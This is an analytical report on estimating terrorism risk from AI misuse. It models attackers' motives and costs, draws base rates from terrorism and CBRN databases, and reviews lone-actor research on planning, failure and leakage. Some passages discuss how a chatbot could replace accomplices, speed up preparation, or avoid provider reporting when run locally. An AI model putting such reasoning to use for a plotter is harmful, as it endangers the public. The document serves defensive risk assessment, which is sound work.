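Berman and Laitin think that volunteers are fairly easy to find, and that the greater problem for an organisation is the accomplices who expect to live. Any of them could sell the plot to the authorities, and the deadlier the planned attack, the more the authorities would pay. In Berman and Laitin's model, a member stays loyal only if belonging to the group is worth more to him than the bribe plus what he could earn outside. Groups that run schools, clinics and welfare services give their members more to lose. They can also demand a sacrifice before admitting anyone, such as years of religious study, which puts off recruits with better prospects elsewhere.

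The numbers are broadly consistent with this. Hamas and Hezbollah, which provide such services, killed an average of 11.4 people per suicide attack between 1981 and 2003, while five groups that don't provide them averaged 3.3. Palestinian Islamic Jihad has a theology much like that of Hamas but little or no service network, and it killed 4.0 people per attack, compared with 7.2 for Hamas. The comparison covers only seven groups, and they differ in many other ways. About 35% of Islamic Jihad's attacks were suicide attacks, the same share as for Hamas, and Berman and Laitin concede that theology may be part of the reason. Henne (2012) gives religion a larger role in *The Ancient Fire*, arguing that it makes suicide attacks more severe whatever a group's goals or organisation, because groups use it to justify their struggle and win public support.

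The evidence that organisers weigh losses against gains is stronger for their choice of tactics. A group always loses a member in a suicide attack, but the police have no attacker to interrogate, so the tactic makes most sense against well-guarded targets from which an attacker would struggle to escape. Between September 2000 and July 2003, the Israeli army recorded 17,405 Palestinian attacks in the West Bank and Gaza, including stone-throwing, and 730 inside Israel, where attackers first had to get past checkpoints. Suicide attacks killed 8 people in the West Bank and Gaza and 401 inside Israel. When Hamas fought the weaker forces of the Palestinian Authority in Gaza in 2007, it used conventional tactics. One of its leaders had told a newspaper in 1995, "We must examine the costs and benefits of continued armed operations."

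If Berman and Laitin are right that betrayal is the main obstacle, AI could help a group even where it adds no new skill, because a system that did one accomplice's job would leave one fewer person who could be bribed to betray the group. The gain would be larger with a model that runs on the group's own computers, since a company running the model might report the plot.

### What the attackers want

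An actor can weigh costs in pursuit of almost any goal, and the political scientist Max Abrahms doubts that terrorists' main goal is political. The usual account, which he calls the strategic model, assumes that terrorists have fairly stable political goals, compare the main ways of pursuing them, and choose terrorism when it promises the best political return. *What Terrorists Really Want* (Abrahms, 2008) describes seven common habits of terrorist groups that contradict this model. For instance, they reject compromises that would give them much of what they demand, often fight rivals who have the same platform, and resist disbanding once their grievance no longer exists. Terrorism also isn't usually a last resort. Abrahms cites research on Italian groups that used it from the start of a wave of protest, when they had plenty of lawful alternatives.

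He argues that people take part mainly for close ties with fellow terrorists. He regards this as rational, since people reasonably value friendship and belonging. Including this motive in the payoff rule would add a benefit that the attacker receives whether or not the attack succeeds. Suppose a man would give up $150,000 to keep his comrades' respect but doesn't care about the cause or prison. An attack that costs $100,000 leaves him $50,000 ahead even if it is certain to fail. AI that tripled his odds of success would not change his decision, and neither would a safeguard that cut them to zero, as long as his comrades still gave him credit for trying.

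Terrorism rarely works, but this is weaker evidence against the strategic model than it first appears. Abrahms found that none of 28 well-known campaigns achieved its policy goals by attacking civilians, and *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* cites a later count in which 4% of 648 groups obtained their strategic demands. But the ideological actor in the example attacks with a 5% chance of success, and if she ignored punishment she would also attack at 4%. Someone who cares enough about a goal, or badly overestimates the odds, can pursue it deliberately and still nearly always fail. Refusing a good compromise is harder to reconcile with a political goal. Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) reply in *What Makes Terrorists Tick* that a strategic account can explain all seven habits if it includes what happens inside the group, especially between leaders and the people they claim to represent.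 For example, a leader who would lose his followers by accepting a deal has a strategic reason to turn it down.

That reply saves the strategic model partly by making it more flexible, and the payoff rule has the same weakness. An assessor who can choose any value for success, belonging or martyrdom can explain every attack after it has happened. The values therefore have to come from evidence that predates the attack, such as what people have already given up. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* describes a RAND study of al-Qaeda in Iraq's financial records, which found that, given the risks, members were giving up at least half of their lifetime income. That suggests a rough minimum for what membership was worth to them, although the researchers did not know the members' education or how much they were skimming from the group's crimes.

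For an AI assessment, the dispute matters most when the actor belongs to a group. If members mainly want solidarity, better odds of success from AI will make their attacks more effective but won't draw in many more people. If they mainly want political results, better odds could do both. Without evidence about the particular group, an assessor should calculate the risk in both cases.

### Sacred values

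Psychologists call a value *sacred* when a person refuses to trade it for material goods, so it does not behave like a large sum of money. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Among people who held the value sacred, adding money to the deal increased violent opposition to it. A symbolic concession by the other side, such as giving up a sacred claim of its own, reduced that opposition.

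If these people valued success at $5 million, any payment should have made the deal a little more acceptable. *War as a Moral Imperative* (Ginges and Atran, 2011) later found a similar problem with the chance of success. In its survey and five experiments in the United States, Nigeria and the Middle East, people's judgements about using deadly violence were strikingly insensitive to how well it was likely to work. An attacker who thinks this way would not wait for AI to improve the odds.

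These studies measured attitudes, mostly among people who will never attack anyone, and supporting violence in a survey is much easier than carrying it out. Someone who holds a goal sacred can still make ordinary calculations about how to pursue it. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner in 2009 and expected to die. According to *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, he chose a flight to Detroit over one to Houston or Chicago because the ticket was cheaper.

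An assessor can treat a sacred goal as fixed and still use the payoff rule to model the attacker's choice of method, including whether to use AI. For the decision to attack at all, it is safer to run a second case in which the attacker attacks whenever able to, whatever the odds. If the two cases give similar totals, it does not matter much whether the attacker's values are sacred.

### How ideology restrains attackers

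People may also reject attacks they are able to carry out because of their cause. C. J. M. Drake argued in *The Role of Ideology in Terrorists' Target Selection* (1998) that ideology gives terrorists a moral framework for deciding whom they may attack, and that they then choose among those targets on practical grounds. An animal rights campaigner may think a laboratory director is guilty and a patient is innocent. A sectarian group may consider everyone of another faith a legitimate target, so its ideology restrains it much less.

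The payoff rule can represent this restraint by subtracting the harms the attacker wants to avoid. Suppose the campaigner values stopping the experiments at $5 million but would regard a patient's death as a loss of $40 million. If she thinks a successful attack has a 10% chance of killing a patient, success is worth only $1 million to her. Even if she ignored punishment, she would now attack only with AI, like the profit-seeker who faces no penalty. If the chance of a death were 15%, success would have a negative value to her, so she would not attack even if she were certain to succeed.

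Some groups also hold back to keep the support of local people. Leaders usually have more reason to care about this support than operatives do. Abrahms (2015), in *Why Groups Use Terrorism*, reports that operatives become more inclined to attack civilians as they move further from the leadership and gain autonomy. An assessor should therefore be cautious about applying a group's stated limits to a lone actor who has only read its propaganda, because he may share the group's enemies without depending on its supporters.

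An attacker's wish for publicity can either limit harm or increase it. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, argued in the 1970s that terrorists wanted many people watching rather than many people dead. An attacker who wants an audience has little use for sabotage that nobody notices, such as quietly corrupting an AI model, and may do far less harm than she could. Jenkins later concluded that some terrorists had come to want many deaths as well as many viewers. Abrahms's observation that groups generally do not claim their attacks also complicates the argument, because an unclaimed bombing still gets on the news and frightens people but does less to advertise a particular cause.

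Some apparent restraint is tactical rather than moral. Berman and Laitin found that about 90% of suicide attacks in their data were against people of a different religion from the attackers'. The same groups often killed fellow believers by other means, so the pattern does not show a rule against killing them. Their explanation is that attackers blend in more easily among people who look and speak like them, so they can shoot someone and escape. Such restraint would disappear as soon as the tactical situation changed. Before recording a limit, an assessor should look for cases in which the group could easily have crossed it and did not.

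Feldman and Ruffle's *Religious Terrorism* (2008) gives another reason not to judge restraint by the type of ideology. In their data on domestic terrorism across many countries, religious groups carried out fewer attacks on average than groups with other ideologies, such as nationalists and communists. Yet the religious groups in Berman and Laitin's data include some of the deadliest. An assessor could not tell from the entry "religious extremist" alone whether to expect many attacks or a few severe ones.

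### The actor profile

The profile should record the attributes that could change the actor's decision to attack. Skill belongs in a separate entry, for the reasons given earlier. The last column of the table below describes the invented campaigner.

| Attribute | What to record | Campaigner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What counts as success, and how much she would give up for it | End the experiments; $3 million to $8 million |
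| Value of taking part | What she gains even if the attack fails | Very little, since she belongs to no group |
| Sacred values | What she would refuse to trade for money | Animals' lives |
| Weight on punishment | From 0 upwards, including the loss of anything prison would interrupt | 0 to 0.5 |
| Believed odds | Her own estimate of success, beside the real one | 5% without AI, 15% with it |
| Means | The most money and time she can spend | $20,000 and two years of evenings |
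| Limits | Targets and harms she rules out or wants to avoid | A patient's death, as a loss of $40 million |
| Audience | Who has to notice, and whose approval she needs | The press; other campaigners |
| Ties | Accomplices who could betray her, and leaders who could restrain her | None |
| Evidence | The source of each entry, and how far to trust it | Invented |

Most entries for a real actor will be guesses, so it is useful to check which ones affect the result. If the campaigner believes that no patient is in danger, she attacks with AI at every value in these ranges. Without AI, her decision depends on the values used. For example, if success is worth $3 million to her, she attacks only if her weight on punishment is below 0.25, which is in the middle of her range. The assessor can therefore be confident that she would attack with AI, but not that access to AI would cause the attack.

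Her belief about patients matters more than either of those guesses. If she comes to think that success has a 10% chance of killing a patient, she values it $4 million less. She would then not attack at the bottom of the range, even if she had AI and was certain to succeed, but at the top she would still attack with AI, however much weight she gave to punishment. An assessor with time to research only one entry should find out how campaigners like her have behaved when an attack put bystanders at risk.

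## Estimating how many ideological actors would try

An actor profile describes how one kind of person decides whether to attack. To turn it into an attempt rate, an assessor has to estimate how many such people there are and how often they act. Nobody can count them directly, so assessors usually start with the record of past attacks and narrow it to the actors and weapons in the threat model.

### Starting from all terrorism

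The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counts 2,944 terrorist attacks and 5,582 deaths in 2025. Attacks fell by 22% from the previous year, and deaths fell by 28%, to about half of the 2015 peak of 10,882 deaths. But deaths in Western countries rose from 15 to 57, largely because of a few mass killings such as the one at Bondi Beach in Australia.

The worldwide totals mostly describe wars and include attacks on soldiers. In Burkina Faso, for example, attackers killed 643 police and soldiers and 157 civilians. Insurgents who attack army bases have little in common with a lone campaigner using a chatbot, so an assessor interested in American users should start from the 13 attacks in the United States. Because that count is small, it is better to average several years. If the true average were 13 a year, chance alone would often produce yearly counts anywhere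 from 6 to 20.

The Global Terrorism Database goes back to 1970, so it can show longer trends. The commercial database behind the index starts in 2007 and has different rules for what counts as an attack, so a rate from one database and a later rate from the other can differ even if nothing has changed.

Counts of attacks leave out people who were stopped before they could attack. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, security services foiled 68% of plots involving only adults between 2022 and 2025, and 97% of those involving a minor. If the adult rate applied to the United States, 13 attacks would imply about 41 plots. An assessor can use either number, as long as the chance of success is estimated from the same starting point. For the 41 plots, it has to include the 32% chance of not being foiled. The 13 attacks already exclude foiled plots, so multiplying 13 by 32% would subtract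 those plots twice. The larger number is usually more useful for assessing AI misuse, because a plotter may consult a chatbot months before being arrested.

### Actors who sought CBRN weapons

The main record of CBRN terrorism comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Its *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* listed 517 ideologically motivated events between 1990 and 2016, including attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots". *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the database's successor, which has 593 events up to mid-2024. The researchers also added older cases that they had missed, so the difference of 76 is not a count of events after 2016.

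| Record | Period | Count | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terrorist attacks, worldwide | 2025 | 2,944 | 2,944 |
| All terrorist attacks, United States | 2025 | 13 | 13 |
| Ideological CBRN events, including plots | 1990 to mid-2024 | 593 | 17 |
| CBRN attacks and attempted attacks | 1990 to mid-2024 | 284 | 8 |
| Biological attacks and attempted attacks | 1990 to mid-2024 | 28 | 0.8 |

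The CBRN averages are too high for the present, since no year after 2017 has had more than ten events of any type. The peaks came from a few organisations: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. The averages are also too high for most places, since at least 122 of the 284 attacks took place amid an insurgency and every attack since 2021 has been in Russia or Ukraine. Individuals acting alone account for 14% of events, or two to three a year worldwide, including plots.

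"CBRN" also covers very different kinds of acts. All 22 anti-abortion events in the data reached the stage of an attack, compared with only 2 of the 22 right-wing events. This is probably because many of the anti-abortion events involved butyric acid, a foul-smelling liquid that is easy to get and rarely kills. An assessor who counted attacks and ignored plots would rank anti-abortion activists far above the extreme right as a CBRN threat, but the correct order for deadly weapons could easily be the reverse. The database records 546 known deaths from CBRN agents, about a tenth of the deaths from all terrorism in 2025 alone.

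The record for biological weapons is longer. For *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, revised 2001), Carus searched public sources for cases from the whole twentieth century. He defines bioterrorism as the threat or use of biological agents for a political, religious, ecological or other ideological objective. Unlike many official definitions of terrorism, his does not require an intention to intimidate anyone, because that requirement would exclude people whose goal is mass killing.

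Carus found 54 alleged terrorist cases and could substantiate 27. In 13 of those, the perpetrators only made threats or staged hoaxes, and in another six they showed interest but acquired no agent. Eight groups acquired an agent, and five of them used it or tried to. Only one of the five is known to have made anyone ill. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult, contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and sickened about 751 people, none of whom died. The count for the century is therefore 27, 8 or 5, depending on what the assessor considers an attempt.

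Counts based on public sources can be too high or too low. Half of Carus's alleged cases lacked good evidence, so a list built from news stories would include too many cases. But a plotter who tells nobody and then gives up leaves no trace, and some governments reveal little. The Chinese authorities reported 22 events in 1998, all by one group, and only two in the rest of START's period. The United States has more identified perpetrators than any other country, which Binder attributes mainly to its open courts.

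The amount of searching can create an apparent trend. Carus initially thought that 3 of 12 terrorist cases dated from the 1990s. After more research, he counted 19 of 27, which he took as a sign of growing interest. But ideological CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, so an assessor who had extended his trend forward would have expected far too many events.

### What a quiet record can rule out

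No terrorist has ever killed thousands of people with a biological weapon. That does not make the rate zero, and there is a standard way to calculate how high it could be. Suppose the chance of such an attack is *p* every year, and that one year does not affect the next. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this quiet would occur only 5% of the time:

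**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Fifty years without an event give an upper bound of 6% a year. The earlier comparison between pandemics and conventional attacks depended on whether AI raised the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic by about 1 in 3,500. Ruling out a rate that low would take more than 10,000 years without an event.

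The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, so it should not go into the formula as the expected rate. The expected rate depends partly on what the assessor believed beforehand. If she started by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, her average after fifty quiet years would be 1 in 52, or about 2%. An assessor with good reasons to think such attacks are very difficult would end up with a lower rate.

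Secrecy raises the bound. If observers would notice only half of all events, fifty years without a known one would be consistent with a rate of up to about 12% a year. This adjustment matters much more for attempts than for attacks that kill thousands, because nobody would miss such an attack, but someone who fails to grow a pathogen in a garage may never be noticed.

The choice of starting date can mislead too. According to Binder, since 2011 nobody has used or tried to use a biological agent other than a toxin in an attack. The twelve full years from 2012 to 2023 give an upper bound of 22%. Even that is probably too low, because an assessor who starts counting just after the last attack has used the data to choose a period without attacks.

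All of this assumes that *p* is constant, which is unlikely when technology changes. If AI changed *p* three years ago, only the years since then are direct evidence about the current rate, and they are consistent with any value up to 63% a year. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few years.) The older years still contain information about how many people wanted to attack and about obstacles that AI doesn't remove. The formula doesn't determine how much of that information still applies, so the assessor has to argue for her own estimate.

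### People who want mass death

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities. In a 2021 Aeon essay, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), he and Matthew van der Merwe add ideological hatred, revenge and delusion to the possible motives. They argue that for any self-defeating act, however terrible, some fraction of people will choose it, so if mass destruction became easy enough, civilisation would almost certainly be devastated.

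Émile Torres, another philosopher, has written about a narrower group called "omnicidal agents", who would kill everyone if they could. Torres's examples include apocalyptic believers, radical environmentalists, and people who think extinction would be morally good because it would end suffering.

The usual reply is that such people are rare and seldom competent. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* says that few terrorists have contemplated using biological agents, fewer have seriously tried to develop the ability, and fewer still have tried to use them. It considers a small, crude attack likely but the risk of a sophisticated attack with mass deaths low. Binder finds that those who pursue CBRN weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills.

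Much of this disagreement is about how many people have the means. Suppose one person in a million would try to destroy civilisation in a given year if they could. If a thousand people had the means, there would be one attempt every thousand years on average. If a billion did, there would be a thousand attempts a year. The reply describes something like the first case, and Bostrom's thought experiment describes the second. He leaves open whether any technology will ever be that dangerous and that easy to use.

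Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that desire and ability are unrelated, which may be wrong. Delusions or isolation could make months of careful laboratory work harder, which would support the reply. But someone who has calmly concluded that extinction would end suffering need not be disorganised, and a few such people would add more to the risk than many who could never finish the work.

The fraction can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the residual, and argues that assessors should not treat it as a fixed list. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of its members. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence that totalitarianism has this effect, but he is right that experiences can add people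 to the residual or keep them out of it.

### Lack of desire or lack of means

If there have been few attempts, either few people wanted to attack or few thought they could. AI would have a different effect in each case, but the number of past attempts doesn't show which one applies. In the invented example below, a region has had one serious attempt a year, and everyone who wants to attack and thinks they can makes one attempt a year.

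| Explanation | People who want to attack | Share who think they can, before AI | Attempts before AI | Share who think they can, with AI | Attempts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little desire | 2 | 50% | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| Little means | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 5% | 50 |

If attempts were rare because few people wanted to carry them out, AI can at most double the attempt rate, even if it makes the attack possible for everyone. But AI that helps only one person in twenty raises the rate fiftyfold if attempts were rare because few people had the means.

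Evidence supports both explanations, and which one matters more seems to depend on the size of the attack. Carus found that some people clearly wanted to commit mass killing but lacked the ability. In the 1970s, two men founded a group called R.I.S.E., which planned to kill nearly everyone on Earth so that humanity could start again. They had the motive that Bostrom and Torres worry about but came nowhere near their goal.

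For smaller attacks, a lack of means explains much less. START's database of individual perpetrators, which includes criminals, contains 12 people who acted alone and each killed at least five people with CBRN agents, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education, so people without much training have been able to kill several others with poison. The most likely reason that no lone ideological actor in the database has done so is that ideological attackers who wanted a few deaths preferred other weapons. START knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, and at least 12 of these led to a conventional plot.

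Knowing how often people with the means to attack have used them would help. Suppose that for fifty years 100,000 scientists had the skills and equipment to make a dangerous pathogen, and that none of them tried to use one for a cause. That is 5 million person-years without an attempt, and the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.6 attempts per million people per year. Even with that record, there could be up to six attempts a year if AI gave the same ability to 10 million people with the same desires.

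The true number could be far below six, since this is again an upper bound. It could also be higher, because employers screen scientists, scientists have careers to lose, and the other 10 million people might be angrier. The count for real scientists may also not be zero. The FBI concluded that a US Army scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though his motive remains disputed. Counting him as ideological would raise the upper bound from six attempts a year to between nine and ten.

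"Means" includes knowledge, materials, equipment and sometimes accomplices, and a chatbot mainly supplies knowledge. If most of the 1,000 people in the example lack a laboratory, better instructions will not raise the share who can attack to 5%. They might still raise the share who *think* they can, which would lead to more attempts and more failures.

### When AI is the grievance

The estimate so far assumes that AI changes what people can do but not how many want to attack. AI may also give people new reasons to attack. Some will lose their jobs to automation, live next to a data centre they opposed, or lose a relative after long conversations with a chatbot. Others may fear surveillance and automated warfare, or believe that AI will cause human extinction. In many of these cases, responsibility for the harm is spread across many developers, managers and officials, so people may direct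 their anger at whoever and whatever is visible, such as executives, researchers, local politicians, data centres and the substations that power them. The danger is greater if AI changes society faster than courts and regulators can respond, because people are more likely to turn to violence when they believe they have no lawful alternative.

Two incidents in April 2026 fit this account. Someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Four days later, prosecutors allege, a 20-year-old threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had written that the race to build AI would probably end in human extinction.

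Some of these attackers would differ from those usually included in terrorism models. Warehouse workers facing automation and disillusioned AI developers already have access to their workplaces, although there is no known case of such a developer planning violence. Another attacker might break into a data centre to expose its poor security and force the government to regulate, while trying to avoid hurting anyone.

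The main objection is that hundreds of millions of people have grievances of this kind and almost none of them attack anybody. Grievance may be necessary for this sort of violence, but it is a very poor predictor of it. An assessor who derived an attempt rate from opinion polls about AI would get a number that is far too high, and would be treating many law-abiding critics as potential terrorists.

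The threat model should give these actors their own rows, mostly under conventional attacks. An assessment of a single chatbot should put most of their attacks in the baseline, because withdrawing that chatbot would not bring back the jobs or remove the data centres. An assessment of AI as a whole should count the attacks as harm that AI causes, even if the attackers never use it. Either way, the rate is mostly guesswork. The two incidents in April 2026 would make 24 a year if that month were typical, but it stands out because the incidents happened then.

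## Using lone-actor research to estimate persistence and failure

Research on lone actors helps estimate how long attackers will keep going and how often they will fail, neither of which an attempt rate shows. Most of the cases predate capable chatbots, so they mainly describe the baseline without AI help.

### The main datasets

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned a lone attack. It relied mostly on news reports and included only people who had died in the attack or been convicted of it. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examined 55 people in more detail. Most of them came from the earlier 119, so the two studies are not independent evidence. The researchers had police files on five Dutch cases and used court documents, biographies and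 press reports for the others.

The Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism project tried to find every plot by individuals or cells of two or three in 30 European countries from 2000 to 2014. It found 98 plots by 120 people (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016, *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism*). For the United States, *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,433 extremist crimes by individuals and groups from 1990 to 2021.

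The largest recent dataset comes from Mahmut Cengiz and Kutluer Karademir, who describe it in HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism*. It covers 923 lone attacks in 64 countries from 2010 to 2024, about half of them in Israel and the Palestinian territories. It leaves out foiled plots, so it shows how attacks end but not how many plots become attacks.

### Preparation and persistence

Lone attacks are rarely spontaneous. Schuurman and colleagues found at least rudimentary planning in 71% of their cases and a spontaneous decision in only 11%. Preparation typically began months or years before the attack. Jensen and colleagues found that the time from choosing a target to the attack or arrest averaged between one and two years. But 90% of the plots from 2011 to 2021 took less than a year, and some took a few weeks. Plotters in that decade used guns more and explosives less, and a gun attack needs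 less preparation. In a later review, *Lone-actor terrorism*, Gill also concludes that attacks are rarely impulsive, but adds that "things may be changing".

Two attackers from 2011 show how widely persistence varies. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway that July, had prepared for about two years and kept his plans to himself. Arid Uka, who shot dead two American airmen at Frankfurt Airport in March, told the court that he had decided to attack after watching a video the night before. He believed it showed American soldiers raping a Muslim girl, but it was a scene from a feature film. Averaging the two cases would give a preparation time of about a year, which describes neither man. A safeguard that caused a week's delay would have made little difference to Breivik, but it might have given Uka enough time to change his mind or learn that the video was fiction.

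Lone actors' persistence rarely takes the form of repeated attacks. In the HSToday data, the attacker escaped unhurt in only about 21% of cases and was killed, injured or captured in the rest. *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe*, an analysis by the Barcelona research centre CIDOB, finds that most lone actors carry out a single attack.

### Training and weapons

Few lone actors have much relevant training. In Schuurman and colleagues' cases, 15% had a military or paramilitary background, 35% took firearms training and 33% practised shooting on their own. According to Welner's review of *Bombing Alone*, about one in five of the 119 lone actors Gill and colleagues studied had some hands-on training, 46% learned from online sources and 29% rehearsed the attack.

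A lone actor's choice of weapon affects both whether a plot leads to an attack and how many people die. In Europe, Ellis and colleagues found that every plot identified as relying on firearms led to an attack, compared with 92% of those with knives or other blades and 45% of those with explosives. Firearms attacks killed an average of 6.65 people, explosives attacks 0.57 and blade attacks 0.36. Breivik, who used both a bomb and guns, raises the averages for explosives and firearms. His bomb killed eight people, which seems to account for nearly all the deaths from explosives in the data.

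Instructions alone turned few people into capable bombers. Twenty-one of the European perpetrators downloaded training manuals, many of which explained how to make explosives. Ten went on to launch a bomb attack, and only Breivik's bomb killed anyone. The authorities stopped most of the other eleven. Ellis and colleagues suspect that the manuals were partly to blame for the failures. If so, better advice could have helped, but it would have helped the plotters whom the police caught only if it had made them quicker or more careful.

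### How often plots fail

The share of plots that become attacks varies a great deal between datasets.

| Dataset | Attack went ahead | Attack or plot killed someone |
|---|---|---|
| Schuurman and colleagues, 55 lone actors | 74% | Not reported |
| Ellis and colleagues, 98 European plots | 73% | 24% of plots |
| Jensen and colleagues, US plots to harm fewer than four people | 52% | Not reported |
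| Jensen and colleagues, US plots to harm four or more | 28% | Not reported |
| HSToday, 923 lone attacks | Includes attacks only | 28% of attacks |

The American figures include groups, and a plot counts as an attack in them if the plotter fired a gun or set off a bomb, even if nobody was hurt. The 28% success rate for the larger plots falls to 9% if success means harming at least four people. Law enforcement foiled 64% of those plots, and another 8% failed for other reasons, such as a faulty weapon.

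Policing probably explains part of the gap between the American and European figures. Informants were present in nearly 40% of the American cases from 2011 to 2021. Some of those plotters might never have acquired a weapon by themselves. If so, the foiling rate overstates how often the police stop a capable attacker.

The datasets differ less on how often attacks are fatal. In the European data, 73% of plots became attacks and 24% killed someone, so about a third of attacks were fatal. That is close to the 28% in Cengiz and Karademir's data, even though the two datasets cover different countries and years.

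### Outside contact and leakage

Schuurman and colleagues studied 55 lone actors and found that 62% had contact with radicals or extremists, and 31% had at some point belonged to an extremist group or taken part in its activities. Fewer received practical help, with 16% getting some with planning and 29% with preparation. Someone else pressed or directed the person to attack in only two cases.

Estimates of leakage depend on which disclosures are counted. Among the same 55 people, 86% told others about their extremist convictions, but only about a third expressed a wish to carry out an unspecified attack, and 26% revealed a specific plan. Ellis and colleagues found leakage by 46% of perpetrators, and 30% of all perpetrators revealed an intention to act. In Gill and colleagues' data, other people knew something specific about the research, planning or preparation in 58% of cases.

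Leakage can also come too late to act on. *Foreshadowing Terror* (2023), a study of 12 attackers who posted manifestos, found an average gap of one hour and 43 minutes between the post and the attack. Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, posted his intention about a minute before the attack, according to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (2026). Police can use early leakage to intervene, but the most dangerous attackers may provide the least of it. Schuurman and colleagues single out Breivik and Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, as unusually careful.

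### The trade-off between secrecy and help

A person who works alone has no accomplice who could betray him, but also nobody to share the work, teach him a skill or spot his mistakes. Suppose he has an 80% chance of carrying out a simple attack alone and a 20% chance of carrying out a complex one. Five accomplices would raise those chances to 90% and 50% if nobody talked. If each accomplice has a 10% chance of giving the plot away, the chance that all five stay quiet is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Working with them would therefore lower his overall chance of carrying out the simple attack from 80% to 53%, but raise his chance of carrying out the complex one from 20% to 30%.

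The American data are consistent with this. In Jensen and colleagues' statistical model, each additional connection in a plotter's extremist network was associated with 26% higher odds of success. Recruiting for the plot was associated with 82% lower odds, which would reduce a 50% chance of success to about 15%. Existing contacts seem to help, but looking for new ones is dangerous, perhaps because some of them are informants. These are correlations, though, and capable people may simply have more contacts.

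The trade-off may also explain why comparisons of lethality disagree. Schuurman and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.62 deaths per lone attack and about 1.60 per group attack. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, reports that research supports the US government's view that lone actors are the country's deadliest terrorist threat. Schuurman and Carthy (2023), in *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?*, note earlier research showing that lone actors have been deadlier in the United States, while groups have been deadlier elsewhere. Easy access to guns is a likely reason, because a gun lets one untrained person kill many people without help. Jensen and colleagues found that acting alone had no significant effect on success once they accounted for factors such as weapons, targets and informants. An assessor should therefore not apply a fixed discount to every lone actor.

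### What a chatbot could replace

Many assessors worry that a chatbot could give a lone actor some of a group's advantages without the risk of betrayal. In the example above, suppose the chatbot's advice raised his chance of carrying out the complex attack alone from 20% to 35%. He would no longer have a reason to recruit accomplices, because his chance with them is 30%. But if the company running the chatbot had a 20% chance of noticing him and alerting the police in time, his chance of succeeding alone would fall to 28%, and recruiting accomplices would again be slightly better.

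A chatbot can most plausibly replace the adviser. It can explain an unfamiliar subject, help with a schedule and point out errors in a plan that the user describes accurately. Saving time could matter as much as adding skill. If a plotter has a 5% chance of discovery each month, he has a 54% chance of remaining undetected for a year and a 74% chance for six months. Advice that cut his preparation from a year to six months would therefore make an attack more likely, even if it didn't improve his skills.

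A chatbot cannot supply labour, materials, money, a private place to work or physical practice. Its only information about the user's work is what the user tells or shows it, so it may miss a mistake that an experienced accomplice in the same room would see at once. It can also introduce mistakes, and a person working alone has nobody else to question its advice.

The effect on motivation is harder to predict. Many lone actors start gathering weapons before they have settled on a plan, so Schuurman and colleagues suggest that some fit their intentions to what they think they can do. For such people, a chatbot that made an attack feel possible might strengthen their wish to carry it out. But given the European figures for guns and explosives, a would-be gunman might well kill fewer people if a chatbot persuaded him to build a bomb instead. Some lone actors have since consulted chatbots, but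 none of these datasets was designed to measure whether that helped them.

### Limits of the data

These datasets miss people who quietly give up too, so they probably overstate persistence among everyone who starts. Schuurman and colleagues also selected the cases with the most information about planning, which favours people who prepared for a long time or left evidence of their plans.

Short lists of attacks can exaggerate lethality. Small Wars Journal (2026) counts 152 deaths in 29 lone attacks in France and Germany between 2015 and 2025, or 5.2 per attack. Cengiz and Karademir's much larger dataset averages 1.0. One very deadly attack can greatly raise the average for a list of 29, and press coverage makes such attacks easier to find.

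Missing information widens the ranges further. Schuurman and colleagues found firearms training in 35% of their cases but had no information for another 29%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 64%. Police records can fill some of these gaps. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* used non-public data on British cases and found that the vast majority showed signs of grievance, growing intent, increasing capability and planning beforehand, so the general pattern is not just a product of news coverage.

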